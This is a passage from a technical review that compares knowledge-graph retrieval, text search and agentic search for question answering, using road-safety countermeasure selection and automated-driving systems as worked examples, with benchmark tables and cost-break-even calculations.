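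Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph database. Their employment there makes their negative result on MedQA more credible, but it is also a reason to repeat their positive result with real private data.

#### Niche graphs without a text comparison

Several studies of smaller fields report clear gains from a graph. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, a graph raised the average accuracy rating on 80 questions from 2.02 to 3.05. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieval from the UMLS improved Llama 3 8B's performance on two biomedical question sets. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* tests a graph of rare genetic diseases, and *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*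 combines several curated sources.

All four studies compare a model that uses a graph with one that has no outside knowledge. Their results support grounding in a niche field, but a text search over the same facts might have done as well. The federated study also took its questions from DrugMechDB, a curated graph of how drugs act, which favours a system that retrieves the same kind of links.

#### Three-way tests on one corpus

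da Cruz, Tavares and Belo (2025), in *Ontology Learning and Knowledge Graph Construction*, come closer to a curated graph. They took the schema from a company's database, so the allowed entity types and relations reflect how the company organises its work, and used a model to fill it from one grant application. They graded 20 questions by hand:

| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Wrong | "I don't know" |
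|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Database schema, triples only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Database schema, with text chunks | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A careful schema did not make up for the loss of the triples' source text. The same graph gave 4 correct answers without the text chunks and 18 with them attached. That is only six more than text retrieval, on one document that the company wrote about itself. Text retrieval gave no wrong answers, which an engineer might value more than the extra correct ones.

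In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic wrote 250 questions that patients might ask after surgery and used them to compare text retrieval, a knowledge graph and a hybrid of the two. All three systems used the same corpus and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three clinicians graded all 750 answers without knowing which system had produced them. The graph alone answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, text retrieval 94.8% and the hybrid 96.8%. The hybrid's lead over text retrieval was five questions, which was not statistically significant.

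The graph system had eight types of entity, five types of relation and access to the source chunks behind its triples. Its weak point was probably the wording of the questions, since the team notes that patients who ask whether they can have a glass of wine don't use the terms that a graph contains. All three systems applied the same rules to the 50 of the 250 questions that were emergencies or off-topic, so the gap on ordinary questions may be wider than the gap in the totals.

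This graph was also uncurated. Prabha and colleagues built it from the corpus with rules and chose not to align it with the UMLS, partly because most hospitals' own documents have no such alignment. They therefore describe the 56.0% as a lower bound, which a better graph should improve on.

None of these studies compares a curated graph with text search over the same expert-checked facts. A traffic safety team could run that test with little effort using the CMF Clearinghouse export. One program would turn each row into triples, and another would turn it into a short passage stating the treatment, crash type, earlier signal, factor and star rating. Both systems would then hold the same facts, so if the graph answered more questions correctly, its links would be the likely reason. If the two tied, the team could keep the text index, which is easier to build and update.

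## Letting the model search repeatedly

Most of the comparisons so far gave each system a single search. In agentic search, the model reasons about the question, writes a query, reads the results, and then either answers or writes another query. Enough rounds of this might make a graph unnecessary, because the model can find for itself the links that the graph would have stored.

In the left-turn case, the model can use words from passage A in a second search, which finds passage B. It can also infer that a left-turn-opposing crash is a type of left-turn crash, the link that a strict extractor would leave out of a graph.

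Some systems plan the chain of queries in advance. For example, to find how often plague struck the place where the creator of *The Worship of Venus* died, an agent called GraphSearch splits the question into three queries: who created the work, where that person died, and how often plague struck there. Each answer fills a blank in the next query.

The model can also retry a failed search. Suppose each search has an 80% chance of finding the passage it needs. Three searches in a row all succeed 51% of the time, which is also the chance that a three-link path is intact in a graph missing a fifth of its links. Retrying can't recover a missing link in the graph, but it can help with text search. If the model notices each failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 88%. The 88% is optimistic, because a reworded query often fails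 for the same reason as the first.

In return, every extra round takes time and tokens, while following a stored edge costs almost nothing.

### RAGSearch

Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tested how far repeated searching can replace a graph. Their benchmark, RAGSearch, published in April, runs the same kinds of agent over dense text retrieval and over five graph or tree methods. The main tests use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, in four set-ups:

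- *One search*, with no loop.
- *Search-o1*, in which the model searches when its reasoning runs into a gap, and condenses what it reads before continuing.
- *GraphSearch*, which splits the question, checks whether the evidence supports a draft answer, and searches again if it doesn't.
- *Trained agents*, which learned when to search by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers in the right format.

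An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. With one search, the graph methods led by only 0.5 points on general questions but by 27.2 on multi-hop ones. These are the averages over three multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique):

| Set-up | Text | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
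| Trained agents | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap between graph and text retrieval. They report an average gap of 26.6 points for the two untrained agents, but the gap shrank under only one of them, Search-o1, and it did so because the graph score fell by 5.5 points while the text score hardly changed. GraphSearch widened the gap because it helped both kinds of retrieval but helped graphs more.

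The scoring rule also affects the size of the gap, because a long response is more likely to contain the answer somewhere. On F1, which penalises extra words, the HotpotQA gap under Search-o1 was 2.5 points instead of 9.0. On Musique, whose questions need up to four links, the gap was near 20 points on both measures.

Larger models reduced the average gap, though sometimes only slightly. Over four question sets, two of them general, the average gap for trained agents fell from 14.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model to 9.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For Search-o1, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters lowered the average gap only from 7.8 to 7.2 points, and the gap on Musique widened from 19.8 to 23.4.

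#### Different corpora

The text system searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph methods, according to the appendix, used only the context that comes with each benchmark question, a far smaller pool that normally includes the right passages. The 27-point gap therefore combines the effect of the graph with the effect of an easier search. In earlier studies where both methods searched the same documents once, HippoRAG2 led text retrieval by 3 to 12 points on multi-hop questions from Wikipedia, which is probably closer to what the graph itself adds.

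One result doesn't fit this explanation. On HotpotQA under Search-o1, Fan and colleagues report that text retrieval found the right documents 79.4% of the time and HippoRAG2 80.3%, but their answer scores differed by about nine points. They don't explain what they counted as finding the right documents. If the two figures are comparable, the gap in answer scores came from how the model used the documents.

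Results within the text column are still comparable. Repeated searching added 0 to 8 points to text retrieval on multi-hop questions, so for this small, old model it was a weak substitute for making the right passages easier to find.

### Newer agents on a shared corpus

Two studies from the second half of 2026 give text and graph agents the same documents, and they point in different directions.

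In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 500 questions about a fictional company's documents. They enlarged the corpus in steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, always keeping the documents that contained the answers and a fixed set of decoys. Qwen3.6-27B generated all the answers. One system, a file agent, could list folders, search for exact words and open files, using up to 80 model calls per question. Answers earned credit for each required fact, but an answer that was wrong overall scored zero.

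| Method | Tokens to build, smallest corpus | Tokens per question, smallest corpus | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 131,876 documents | Score, 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search, once | 0 | 5,800 | 74.7 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| File agent | 0 | 226,000 | 77.4 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
| HippoRAG2, once | 7.5 million | 6,500 | 66.2 | 41.0 | not built |

The file agent did well on a small corpus but badly on a large one. Its word search returns up to 30 matching files without ranking them by relevance, so with half a million documents the right file may not be among the results. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent BM25 as its search tool, its score on 150 questions over the full corpus rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for a single BM25 search. Its token use fell from 895,000 to 101,000 per question.

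Letting the agent explore HippoRAG2's graph step by step raised the graph's scores by up to 14.5 points, but the file agent still did better at six of the seven corpus sizes compared. At the largest, 42,587 documents, it led by more than 10 points.

Company questions tend to contain exact project names, and the decoys resemble the right documents in meaning, so the test favours keyword search. When Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, BM25 scored 63.9 and the file agent scored 73.3 on the smallest corpus. A homeowner who asks about a "cottage" instead of an accessory dwelling unit would cause the same difficulty.

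Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Misleads*, found a benefit from a different kind of graph. Their system, SCI, links two documents if both mention the same uncommon name. A small recognition model finds the names, so building the graph needs no large language model. The agent sees a map of the best documents with the paths that connect them, and can ask for the neighbours of any document. They tested it in October on 830 difficult research questions over 100,195 web pages, using three low-priced models from 2026. Dividing their total bills by 830 gives the cost per question:

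| System | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools only (DCI) | 78.1%, 6.4¢ | 83.9%, 4.9¢ | 84.6%, 7.4¢ |
| File tools with relevance ranking (RARG++) | 88.9%, 1.8¢ | 93.9%, 2.3¢ | 86.1%, 7.4¢ |
| Document graph (AtlasNav) | 79.4%, 2.2¢ | 93.6%, 2.6¢ | 91.2%, 4.0¢ |
| Document graph (SCI) | 91.1%, 1.4¢ | 95.3%, 1.4¢ | 94.9%, 3.7¢ |

SCI was the most accurate and the cheapest with all three models, but Li and colleagues designed it, and the costs exclude building its graph. The other document graph did worse than ranked text search with two of the three models, so a team can't assume that a graph will help.

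The way SCI ranks documents probably explains part of the difference. Many graph searches, including HippoRAG2's, add up all the routes that lead to a document, so a document with many links rises whether or not it is relevant. When Li and colleagues added random links to irrelevant documents, the average rank of those documents under such a search improved from 51st to 25th. SCI instead uses

score = M / √b

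Here M is the strength of the single best path to the document, and b is the chance that a random walk through the graph ends up there. A popular document with M = 0.04 and b = 0.0004 scores 0.04/0.02 = 2. An obscure one with M = 0.02 and b = 0.000025 scores 0.02/0.005 = 4 and ranks higher, although its path is half as strong.

Li and colleagues also tested three published graph methods on 100 of the questions, with a pool of 1,545 documents. With one search each, HippoRAG2 answered 42% correctly and the other two 28%. When GPT-6-Luna could search the same graphs repeatedly, accuracy rose to between 83% and 89%. A team that already has a graph should therefore try letting the model search it repeatedly before building a better one.

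### When to search

A model can also search too often. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built a system that decides after each step of reasoning whether a search is worthwhile. It first estimates how uncertain the step is:

uncertainty = 0.40·V + 0.35·E + 0.25·C

V is the model's stated doubt, E measures how poorly or ambiguously the corpus covers the names in the step, and C measures how much three alternative continuations disagree. A small trained network then uses this score and the reasoning and searches so far to decide.

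One question was who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model's confidence in 1989 was high, so it did not search for the year. Its confidence in the film was lower, so it searched to check the film and then searched again for the director. A system that searches after every sentence made four searches on the same question.

With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the system averaged an F1 score of 70.9 on three multi-hop question sets, compared with 60.8 for a single search and 66.5 for searching after every sentence. On Musique it made 1.8 searches per question, compared with 3.4 when searching after every sentence. Its lead over sentence-by-sentence searching grew from 3.2 points on two-link questions to 8.4 on four-link ones. Much of the gain comes from the timing of the searches, because making the same number at random moments scored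 62.7 on Musique, against 71.2 for the full system.

The financial saving was smaller because the reasoning uses most of the tokens. At the price of the full DeepSeek-R1 model, a question cost 2.1 cents instead of 2.5.

Guo and colleagues found that searches helped most when the reasoning involved rare entities, those in fewer than 100 documents, or lacked a fact connecting two entities. Searches hurt when they interrupted the model while it was still working out an approach (31% of failures) or returned results that contradicted sound reasoning (18%). Such interruptions may help explain why searching brought no net gain on the MATH-500 problems, where the main difficulty is choosing an approach. An engineering system could have the model name the crash type and candidate treatments first, then search only when it needs a factor.

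### Stopping too early and copying wrongly

A model that controls its own searches can also stop too soon. *SPIEVAL* (Ye, Sheng et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on 250 phone-assistant tasks, such as "Call my manager", with the necessary facts scattered across ten apps. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks.

All nine models searched less on tasks they failed than on tasks they completed, by 1.0 to 3.8 searches on average. Harder tasks should need more searching, so the models were probably accepting the first plausible record. Putting the relevant records in the prompt raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 66.8%. Showing every match at once instead of five per page raised it only to 36.0%, which suggests the models often failed to write a query that would find the right record.

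An agent can make the same mistake with the flashing yellow arrow. It may find the factor of 0.548, which looks plausible, and stop searching, although the factor is 1.910 at intersections that previously had a protected phase. A team can check for early stopping by logging the number of searches per question and comparing right answers with wrong ones. If the agent searched less before its wrong answers, the team could require one more search, for exceptions and conflicting results, before the agent answers.

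Another failure occurs after the model has found the right text. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long table of numbered keys and random values. In one task the prompt named the key, and in the other the model had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the key.

Every model was worse at retrieving a value when it first had to work out the key. With prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode gave the right value 72.9% of the time when the prompt named the key and 53.4% when the model had to work it out. With prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the figures were 37.0% and 14.9%. Errors in the mathematics explain little of this drop. When Whitecross and Rahimi took cases where the model had solved the mathematics correctly and inserted the right key and the start of its row, the model still completed the row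 correctly only 52.5% of the time with shorter prompts and 17.9% with longer ones.

They train the model to quote its source during reasoning, while a program blocks any word that would depart from the original text. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the reasoning task from 23.0% to 97.6% with short prompts. They tested no large models, which probably copy more reliably. But a crash modification factor resembles those random values, since a model could not infer from the surrounding text that 1.910 is right and 1.190 is wrong. The simplest protection is to let the model choose the row and have a program copy the number into the answer.

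### When a graph repays its indexing cost

Building a graph is worthwhile once the team has asked enough questions to recover the cost. The number of questions, N, must satisfy

N > B / (t − g + v·Δ)

B is the cost of building the graph, t is the cost of answering a question with text search, and g is the cost of answering it with the graph. Δ is the graph's gain in accuracy, and v is what one more correct answer is worth to the team. If the denominator is zero or negative, the graph never repays its cost.

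Whether building a graph saves tokens overall depends heavily on which text system the team would otherwise use. On Wang and colleagues' smallest corpus, HippoRAG2 used 7.5 million tokens to build its graph and 6,500 per question, while the file agent used 226,000 per question. The graph therefore uses fewer tokens in total after about 35 questions (7,500,000 / 219,500). But it never uses fewer than a single BM25 search, which took 5,800 tokens per question and needed no language model to build its index. BM25 also scored 8.5 points higher than the graph.

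Fan and colleagues report language-model charges of $2.85 per million tokens of corpus for HippoRAG2, $13.19 for Microsoft's GraphRAG and nothing for LinearRAG. Other tests give similar or lower figures. *Harness-G* (2026) lists $2.81 to $4.14 for graphs that a language model extracted and nothing for one that a program built. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) gives a total of about $1 per dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model.

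Suppose an agency has 10 million tokens of manuals, about 57 documents the length of the Connecticut testing manual. Building HippoRAG2's graph would cost $28.50. If the agency's costs matched those of Li and colleagues with GPT-6-Luna, each question would cost 1.77 cents with ranked text search and 1.42 cents with the graph. The saving of 0.35 cents per question would cover the cost of building the graph after about 8,100 questions.

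Accuracy matters far more. In the same test, answers using the graph were correct 2.16 percentage points more often. If a correct answer is worth $5 in staff time, that adds 10.8 cents per question, and the graph repays its cost after $28.50 / $0.1115, or about 260 questions. If the graph were 2.16 points less accurate, using it would lose about 10 cents per question.

This example combines the cost of building one system with the savings from another, so the agency should replace every number with its own. It should measure Δ using the same model and documents on both sides of the comparison, and the text side should be an agent that can search repeatedly.

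Staff time can easily cost more than the model charges. If an engineer spends 20 hours at $60 an hour checking the extracted triples, B rises from $28.50 to $1,228.50 and the threshold rises to about 11,000 questions. At 20 questions per working day, reaching that threshold takes more than two years. By then some of the manuals will have changed, and the team will have to extract and check parts of the graph again. Converting the CMF Clearinghouse export with a program avoids the extraction charge and most of the checking, so a graph built that way could repay its cost with a much smaller gain in accuracy.

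## Combining text with structured knowledge: road-safety countermeasures

Han and colleagues tested two ways of combining text and graph retrieval on the MultiHop-RAG news questions. In *routing*, a language model classifies each question as factual or reasoning-based, then sends it to text retrieval or to local search over a graph with community summaries. In *merging*, the system runs both searches and puts the results into one prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, routing improved on the best single method by 1.1% and merging by 6.4%.

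Combining text retrieval with the graph method can help because the two often fail on different questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right on 55.4% of questions, only the graph method on 13.6% and only text retrieval on 11.6%. A router that always picked the right method would therefore have reached 80.6%.

Real routers fall far short of that. A router's choice matters only for the 25.2% of questions on which exactly one method is right, and sending every question to the graph gets 54% of these right (13.6/25.2). To raise overall accuracy one point above that baseline, a router has to get 58% of them right. If the 70B model's answers split similarly, the classifier did little better than always choosing the graph. Some of the splits are also due to chance, since a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and no router can predict that.

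Merging avoids the need to predict, but a merged prompt holds about 13,400 tokens, and text retrieval alone becomes more accurate with a longer prompt. Han and colleagues didn't test text retrieval at that length, so some of the 6.4% gain may come from the extra material rather than the graph. Merging also did little for summaries, with ROUGE-2 scores on the four summarisation sets ranging from 0.3 points below text retrieval's to 0.6 above.

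### Cheaper routers

Calling a large model to classify a question can take as much compute as the graph search it is meant to avoid. In *R²Adapter*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to do this. To make training labels, they ran dense text retrieval and the graph-based HippoRAG2 on 14,969 hard HotpotQA questions and compared how high each method ranked the relevant documents. The two methods tied on 81.9% of questions, the graph method did better on 12.2%, and text retrieval did better on 5.9%.

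The router estimates the probability that each method suits a question, and chooses the graph only if its probability exceeds that of text by more than a set threshold. The researchers set this threshold to favour the graph slightly, because a text search is unlikely to answer a question that needs linked facts, while a graph search on a simple question mostly wastes time. When the router chooses the graph with low confidence, a language model first rewrites the question as triples with blanks. For example, a question about where Zdeno Chára's ice hockey team is based becomes (Chára, captain of, [team]) and ([team], based in, ?).

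The router cut graph searches by up to 59%. On three multi-hop sets, F1 averaged 66.9 with the router, 65.8 with HippoRAG2 on every question and 60.7 with text retrieval alone. The router reduces only searches, because the team still has to build the whole graph.

*Beyond Explicit Edges* instead routes questions by the number of links they need. Questions that need up to two links go to text and those that need more go to the graph, because a passage that contains the answer to a question with few links often mentions something in the question too. Passage B in the left-turn example is an exception, since it never mentions the flashing yellow arrow.

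A model can also choose its source anew for each search. *RouteRAG* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick text, graph or both at every step. Training first rewarded only correct answers, then added a bonus for correct answers that took less search time than average and a penalty for those that took more. The model's average F1 over five question sets was 55.7, against 49.3 for Search-R1, which was also trained with rewards but searches only text. The lead was 13 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but Search-R1 was slightly ahead on the single-fact questions of Natural Questions. The two agents' training also differed, so the graph may not explain the whole lead.

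### Ways to merge two sets of results

When both searches return documents, a program can combine the rankings without comparing their scores, which are on different scales. RouteRAG uses *reciprocal rank fusion*:

score(d) = 1 / (k + rank in text search) + 1 / (k + rank in graph search)

Here d is a document and k is a constant that reduces the advantage of being ranked first. In the left-turn example, the text search ranked the passages A, C, B. Suppose the graph search ranks them B, A, C, and k is 60. Passage A scores 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325, B scores 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 and C scores 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320. The top two are now A and B, the passages the engineer needs, but C, the note about lamps, scores only slightly lower.

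A reranker can do the same job when the graph returns summaries instead of documents. The climate-science system in *Beyond Vector Search* (2026) puts text chunks and community summaries into one list, and a cross-encoder picks the best five regardless of source.

A system can also search the graph first and use text as a fallback. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about a book on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The graph contained neither the book, *Going Infinite*, nor a relation for what a book is about, so the system searched the news text and found the title there. This works when the graph returns nothing. If it returns a plausible but wrong result, such as a crash modification factor that applies to a different earlier signal, the system does not go on to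 search the text.

### From police narratives to treatments

Choosing a road-safety treatment, which engineers call a *countermeasure*, is a good test for combined systems because it draws on both free text (the police narratives) and structured knowledge about which treatments suit which crashes. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, by Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues at the University of Central Florida, describes a complete system of this kind. The data cover 312 crashes that killed or incapacitated someone between 2020 and 2024 at 115 intersections in Lake and Sumter Counties. Of these intersections, 58 had stop signs, 52 had signals and five had neither.

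#### Building the reference lists

GPT-5.5 used each narrative and any crash diagram to extract the type of traffic control, what the signal showed, which driver was at fault, and each vehicle's movement and direction. The researchers reviewed and standardised the results. They also used the narratives to correct the coded records, because the police had misclassified many crashes or filed them under "Other".

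Crash narratives can contain details needed to choose a countermeasure. For one crash, the coded record describes an angle crash at a signalised intersection in daylight. The narrative adds that a southbound driver turned left on a flashing yellow arrow and failed to yield to a northbound car with a green light. The coded record alone could also fit a crash caused by a driver running a red light, which calls for different treatments.

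At the intersection of US 301 and CR 466 in Sumter County, the researchers found five crashes of this type, all with a southbound car turning into the path of a northbound one. Three more crashes, each with an incapacitating injury, involved drivers running a red light. They looked for treatments in the CMF Clearinghouse and FHWA's Proven Safety Countermeasures and recommended three:

| Treatment | Crash modification factor | Crashes the factor covers |
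|---|---|---|
| Protected-only left turns | 0.239 | Left-turn crashes |
| Signal timing changes, including a better yellow interval | 0.67 | Red-light-running crashes |
| Red-light cameras | 0.82 | Left-turn crashes |

If five left-turn crashes are normal for a five-year period at this site, protected-only turns would reduce them to about 5 × 0.239 = 1.2. The real benefit is probably smaller, because sites with unusually many crashes in one period tend to have fewer in the next even without treatment. The camera's factor covers left-turn crashes, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how much cameras would reduce red-light running, the behaviour they target.

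The factor of 0.239 is also far from the 0.01 in passage B, although both describe protected left turns. The two factors probably come from different studies or different earlier signals.

#### Similar sites and association rules

The researchers compiled a reference list like this for every intersection. They then split the sites into 92 for building the system and 23 for testing it, and averaged the results over five different splits.

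For each test site, the system looks for building sites with similar crashes. A small embedding model turns each site's narratives and coded facts into a vector, and cosine similarity produces a shortlist. A cross-encoder then reranks the shortlist, and the final score combines the two:

S = 0.3 × similarity + 0.7 × (reranker score / 10)

A site with a similarity of 0.80 and a reranker score of 5 gets a combined score of 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59. One with a similarity of 0.70 and a reranker score of 8 gets 0.21 + 0.56 = 0.77 and ranks above it. The reranker therefore has most of the influence on which sites the model sees.

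The structured part consists of *association rules*, which record how often a crash feature f and a countermeasure c occur together at the building sites. Two numbers describe each rule:

confidence(f → c) = N(f, c) / N(f)

lift(f → c) = confidence(f → c) / P(c)

N(f) is the number of records with feature f, N(f, c) is the number that also have countermeasure c, and P(c) is the share of all records that have c. Suppose 40 records involve a failure to yield on a flashing yellow arrow, and 30 of these list protected-only turns. The confidence is 30/40 = 0.75. If 25% of all records list protected-only turns, the lift is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the treatment is three times as common in records of this kind of crash as in all records.

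Lift corrects for treatments that are common overall. If 70% of all records list better signs and 72% of the flashing-arrow records do, the confidence is high but the lift is only 1.03. However, a feature with only two records can produce a very high lift by chance. The system also passes along every rule with a lift above zero, including rules with a lift below 1, which mark treatments that are rarer than usual for that feature.

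#### A closed list and an output check

GPT-4o mini makes the recommendation. Its prompt contains the narratives and coded facts for the test site, the similar sites as worked examples, the association rules and the usual number of treatments for such crashes. It also includes a closed list of candidates, made up of every treatment the researchers had assigned to the similar sites. The prompt instructs the model to identify how the crashes happened, reject any candidate that doesn't address the cause, then prioritise treatments with high lift and use the similar sites to fill any gaps.

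A program checks the answer by embedding each treatment in it and finding the most similar entry in the closed list. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.80, the program replaces the model's wording with the standard name. Otherwise, it deletes the treatment.

This prevents invented treatments but has two weaknesses. First, short names with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, so "permissive left-turn phasing" might pass the check and come out as "protected left-turn phasing". Numbering the candidates and having the model return only numbers would avoid that. Second, the system can't recommend a treatment missing from the similar sites, so a new countermeasure in the Clearinghouse would never appear until someone had assigned it to one of the sites used to build the system.

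The model returns only treatment names, so an engineer must look up their crash modification factors or a program must add them from the Clearinghouse export.

### How much each part contributed

The researchers compared the recommendations with their reference lists. Precision is the share of recommended treatments that match the list, recall is the share of the list that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

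| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Treatments recommended per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest classifier | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Association rules alone | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Similar sites, re-ranked by the classifier and rules | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 5 |
| Weighted vote of the other methods | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Full system | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.91 |

The comparison favours the full system because every other method recommended five treatments for each site, while the reference lists average 3.86. Even if one of those methods had found every listed treatment, its precision would have been only about 0.77. When the researchers ran their system without guidance on the number of treatments, it recommended 5.45 per site with an F1 of 0.74. Comparing that figure with 0.61 and 0.67 is fairer, and shows that the language model still helps, but by less than the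 table suggests.

The researchers also removed the other parts one at a time:

| Part removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Association rules | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Three-step selection (cause, lift, similar sites) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Reranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Similar sites as worked examples | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Guidance on the number of treatments | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
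| Engineering reasoning instructions | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Removing the association rules lowered the score most, but the rules alone scored only 0.50, so they are useful mainly in combination with the narratives and similar sites. No run removed text retrieval completely. Without the worked examples, the score dropped to 0.74, but the closed list of candidates still came from the similar sites, so the drop understates how much the system depends on finding similar sites.

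These results support adding structured statistics to text retrieval, but they are not evidence for knowledge graphs, because an association rule isn't a fact in a graph. The triple (protected phasing, has CMF, 0.239) records a finding that an engineer can trace to a study, whereas a rule with a lift of 3 records only that two labels occurred together in one team's data three times as often as chance would predict. The system also never chains rules together, so it does nothing like path retrieval.

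#### Agreement with a list is not fewer crashes

The main problem with the evidence is that the same researchers built the system and made the reference lists used to score it. If they usually chose protected-only turns as the countermeasure for failures to yield on a flashing arrow, the association rules would reflect that habit. A system that followed the rules would then score well at the test sites even if the habit was unsound. Scoring can also miss reading errors. If GPT-5.5 misread a narrative and the researchers didn't notice, the error would affect both the system's input and the reference list.

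The scores also weight every treatment equally. Suppose the reference list for US 301 and CR 466 contains only the three treatments above, and the system recommends the timing changes and cameras but not protected-only turns. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.80, close to the system's average, even though it left out the treatment with the largest effect on the most common crash type.

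The test is also small, with published counts of matching treatments for only 22 sites in two neighbouring counties. The system found at least one listed treatment at all 22, one more site than the random forest. Nine sites had at least five listed treatments, and the system found five or more at three of them. The researchers note that results may differ in other regions and that the system lacks data on traffic volume and road geometry. Traffic volume and geometry both matter for a choice like protected-only turns, which can cause long queues at a busy intersection.

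None of the comparisons includes a language model working without retrieval, so we can't tell how much of the 0.82 depends on the similar sites and rules. In the full system, GPT-4o mini scored 0.82, Llama 3.3 70B 0.75 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lower still. GPT-4o mini is the oldest and probably the least capable of the three, so the ranking may reflect how well the prompt suited that model.

A team that wants to build on this work could run four conditions with the same model:

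1. The narratives and the full list of treatments, with no retrieval.
2. The same, plus similar sites.
3. The same as condition 1, plus association rules.
4. Everything.

Two traffic engineers who did not help build the system should write the reference lists separately. The F1 between their lists would show what a good score is. If it were only 0.70, a score of 0.82 against one team's list would mostly measure how well the system imitates that team. Measuring the effect on crashes would take years, because a city would have to install the treatments and compare crashes before and after, with similar untreated sites as a control.

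### Graph retrieval in other transport systems

Most other transport systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph are for automated driving or motorway operation, and they look up rules instead of choosing treatments.

#### SafeDriveRAG

*SafeDriveRAG*, from 2025, is the most informative because its developers compared it with plain text retrieval. They first built a test, SafeDrive228K, with 228,000 questions, of which 102,000 are about videos of real accidents, 69,000 about photographs of rare hazards, such as an animal crossing the road, and 57,000 about traffic rules and everyday safety. Models did much of the writing. Scripts and GPT-4o-mini filtered the questions, and ten people with driving experience reviewed those GPT-4o-mini had flagged.

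The graph holds entities, images and text chunks from about 1.3 million tokens of laws, driving guides and accident manuals. The system extracts keywords from a question, finds matching entities, and follows links outward for a fixed number of steps. It then scores each chunk by combining graph and text evidence:

S(c) = α · Σ s(q, v) · λ^k + (1 − α) · s(q, c)

Here s(q, c) is the similarity between the question and the chunk, s(q, v) is the similarity between the question and an entity v linked to that chunk, and k is the number of steps from the starting entity to v. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant entities, and α sets the balance between graph and text.

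Suppose α and λ are both 0.5. A chunk with a text similarity of 0.6, linked to one entity two steps away with a similarity of 0.8, scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. A chunk with a text similarity of 0.7 and no linked entity scores 0.35, so the graph link ranks the less similar chunk higher. But the formula adds a term for each linked entity, so it favours text with many links, as HippoRAG2's search does.

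The developers tested five open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, small enough to run in a car. Retrieval from the graph raised the models' average score by 14.57 points on traffic rules, 8.79 on rare hazards and 4.73 on accidents. Documents help most with questions about rules, since manuals contain the rules but not what happened in a particular video. The developers also suspect that some of the input for the accident questions was cut off because the prompts were too long. On multiple-choice questions with several right answers, retrieval lowered the scores of three of the five models.

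The graph contributed much less. On a tenth of the traffic-rule questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.07 with SafeDriveRAG and 60.18 with plain text retrieval. Most of the 14.57 points must come from having the documents at all, although that figure is an average over five models. Graph retrieval took 884 seconds for the whole test, compared with 46 for text retrieval. If the test had about 5,700 questions, that is 0.16 seconds per question compared with less than 0.01. The delay would matter in a moving car but not in an engineer's office work.

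#### Driving theory tests

Driving theory tests check whether a model knows the rules of the road. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar found in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) that leading models did well on basic rules but were weak on numbers and complicated right-of-way situations. Earlier, He, Wu and colleagues at the University of Essex used the questions that models get wrong to find gaps in their understanding of traffic rules.

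The Essex group has since built a graph that links written rules to the meanings of traffic signs. Pei, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancement of Large Language Models Driving Knowledge for Practical Autonomous Driving Decision* that retrieving from it improved theory-test results by more than 10%. When they turned test questions into realistic driving scenarios and had models decide what to do, results improved by more than 13%. On LingoQA, a set of questions about real driving, the average improvement was 44.87%.

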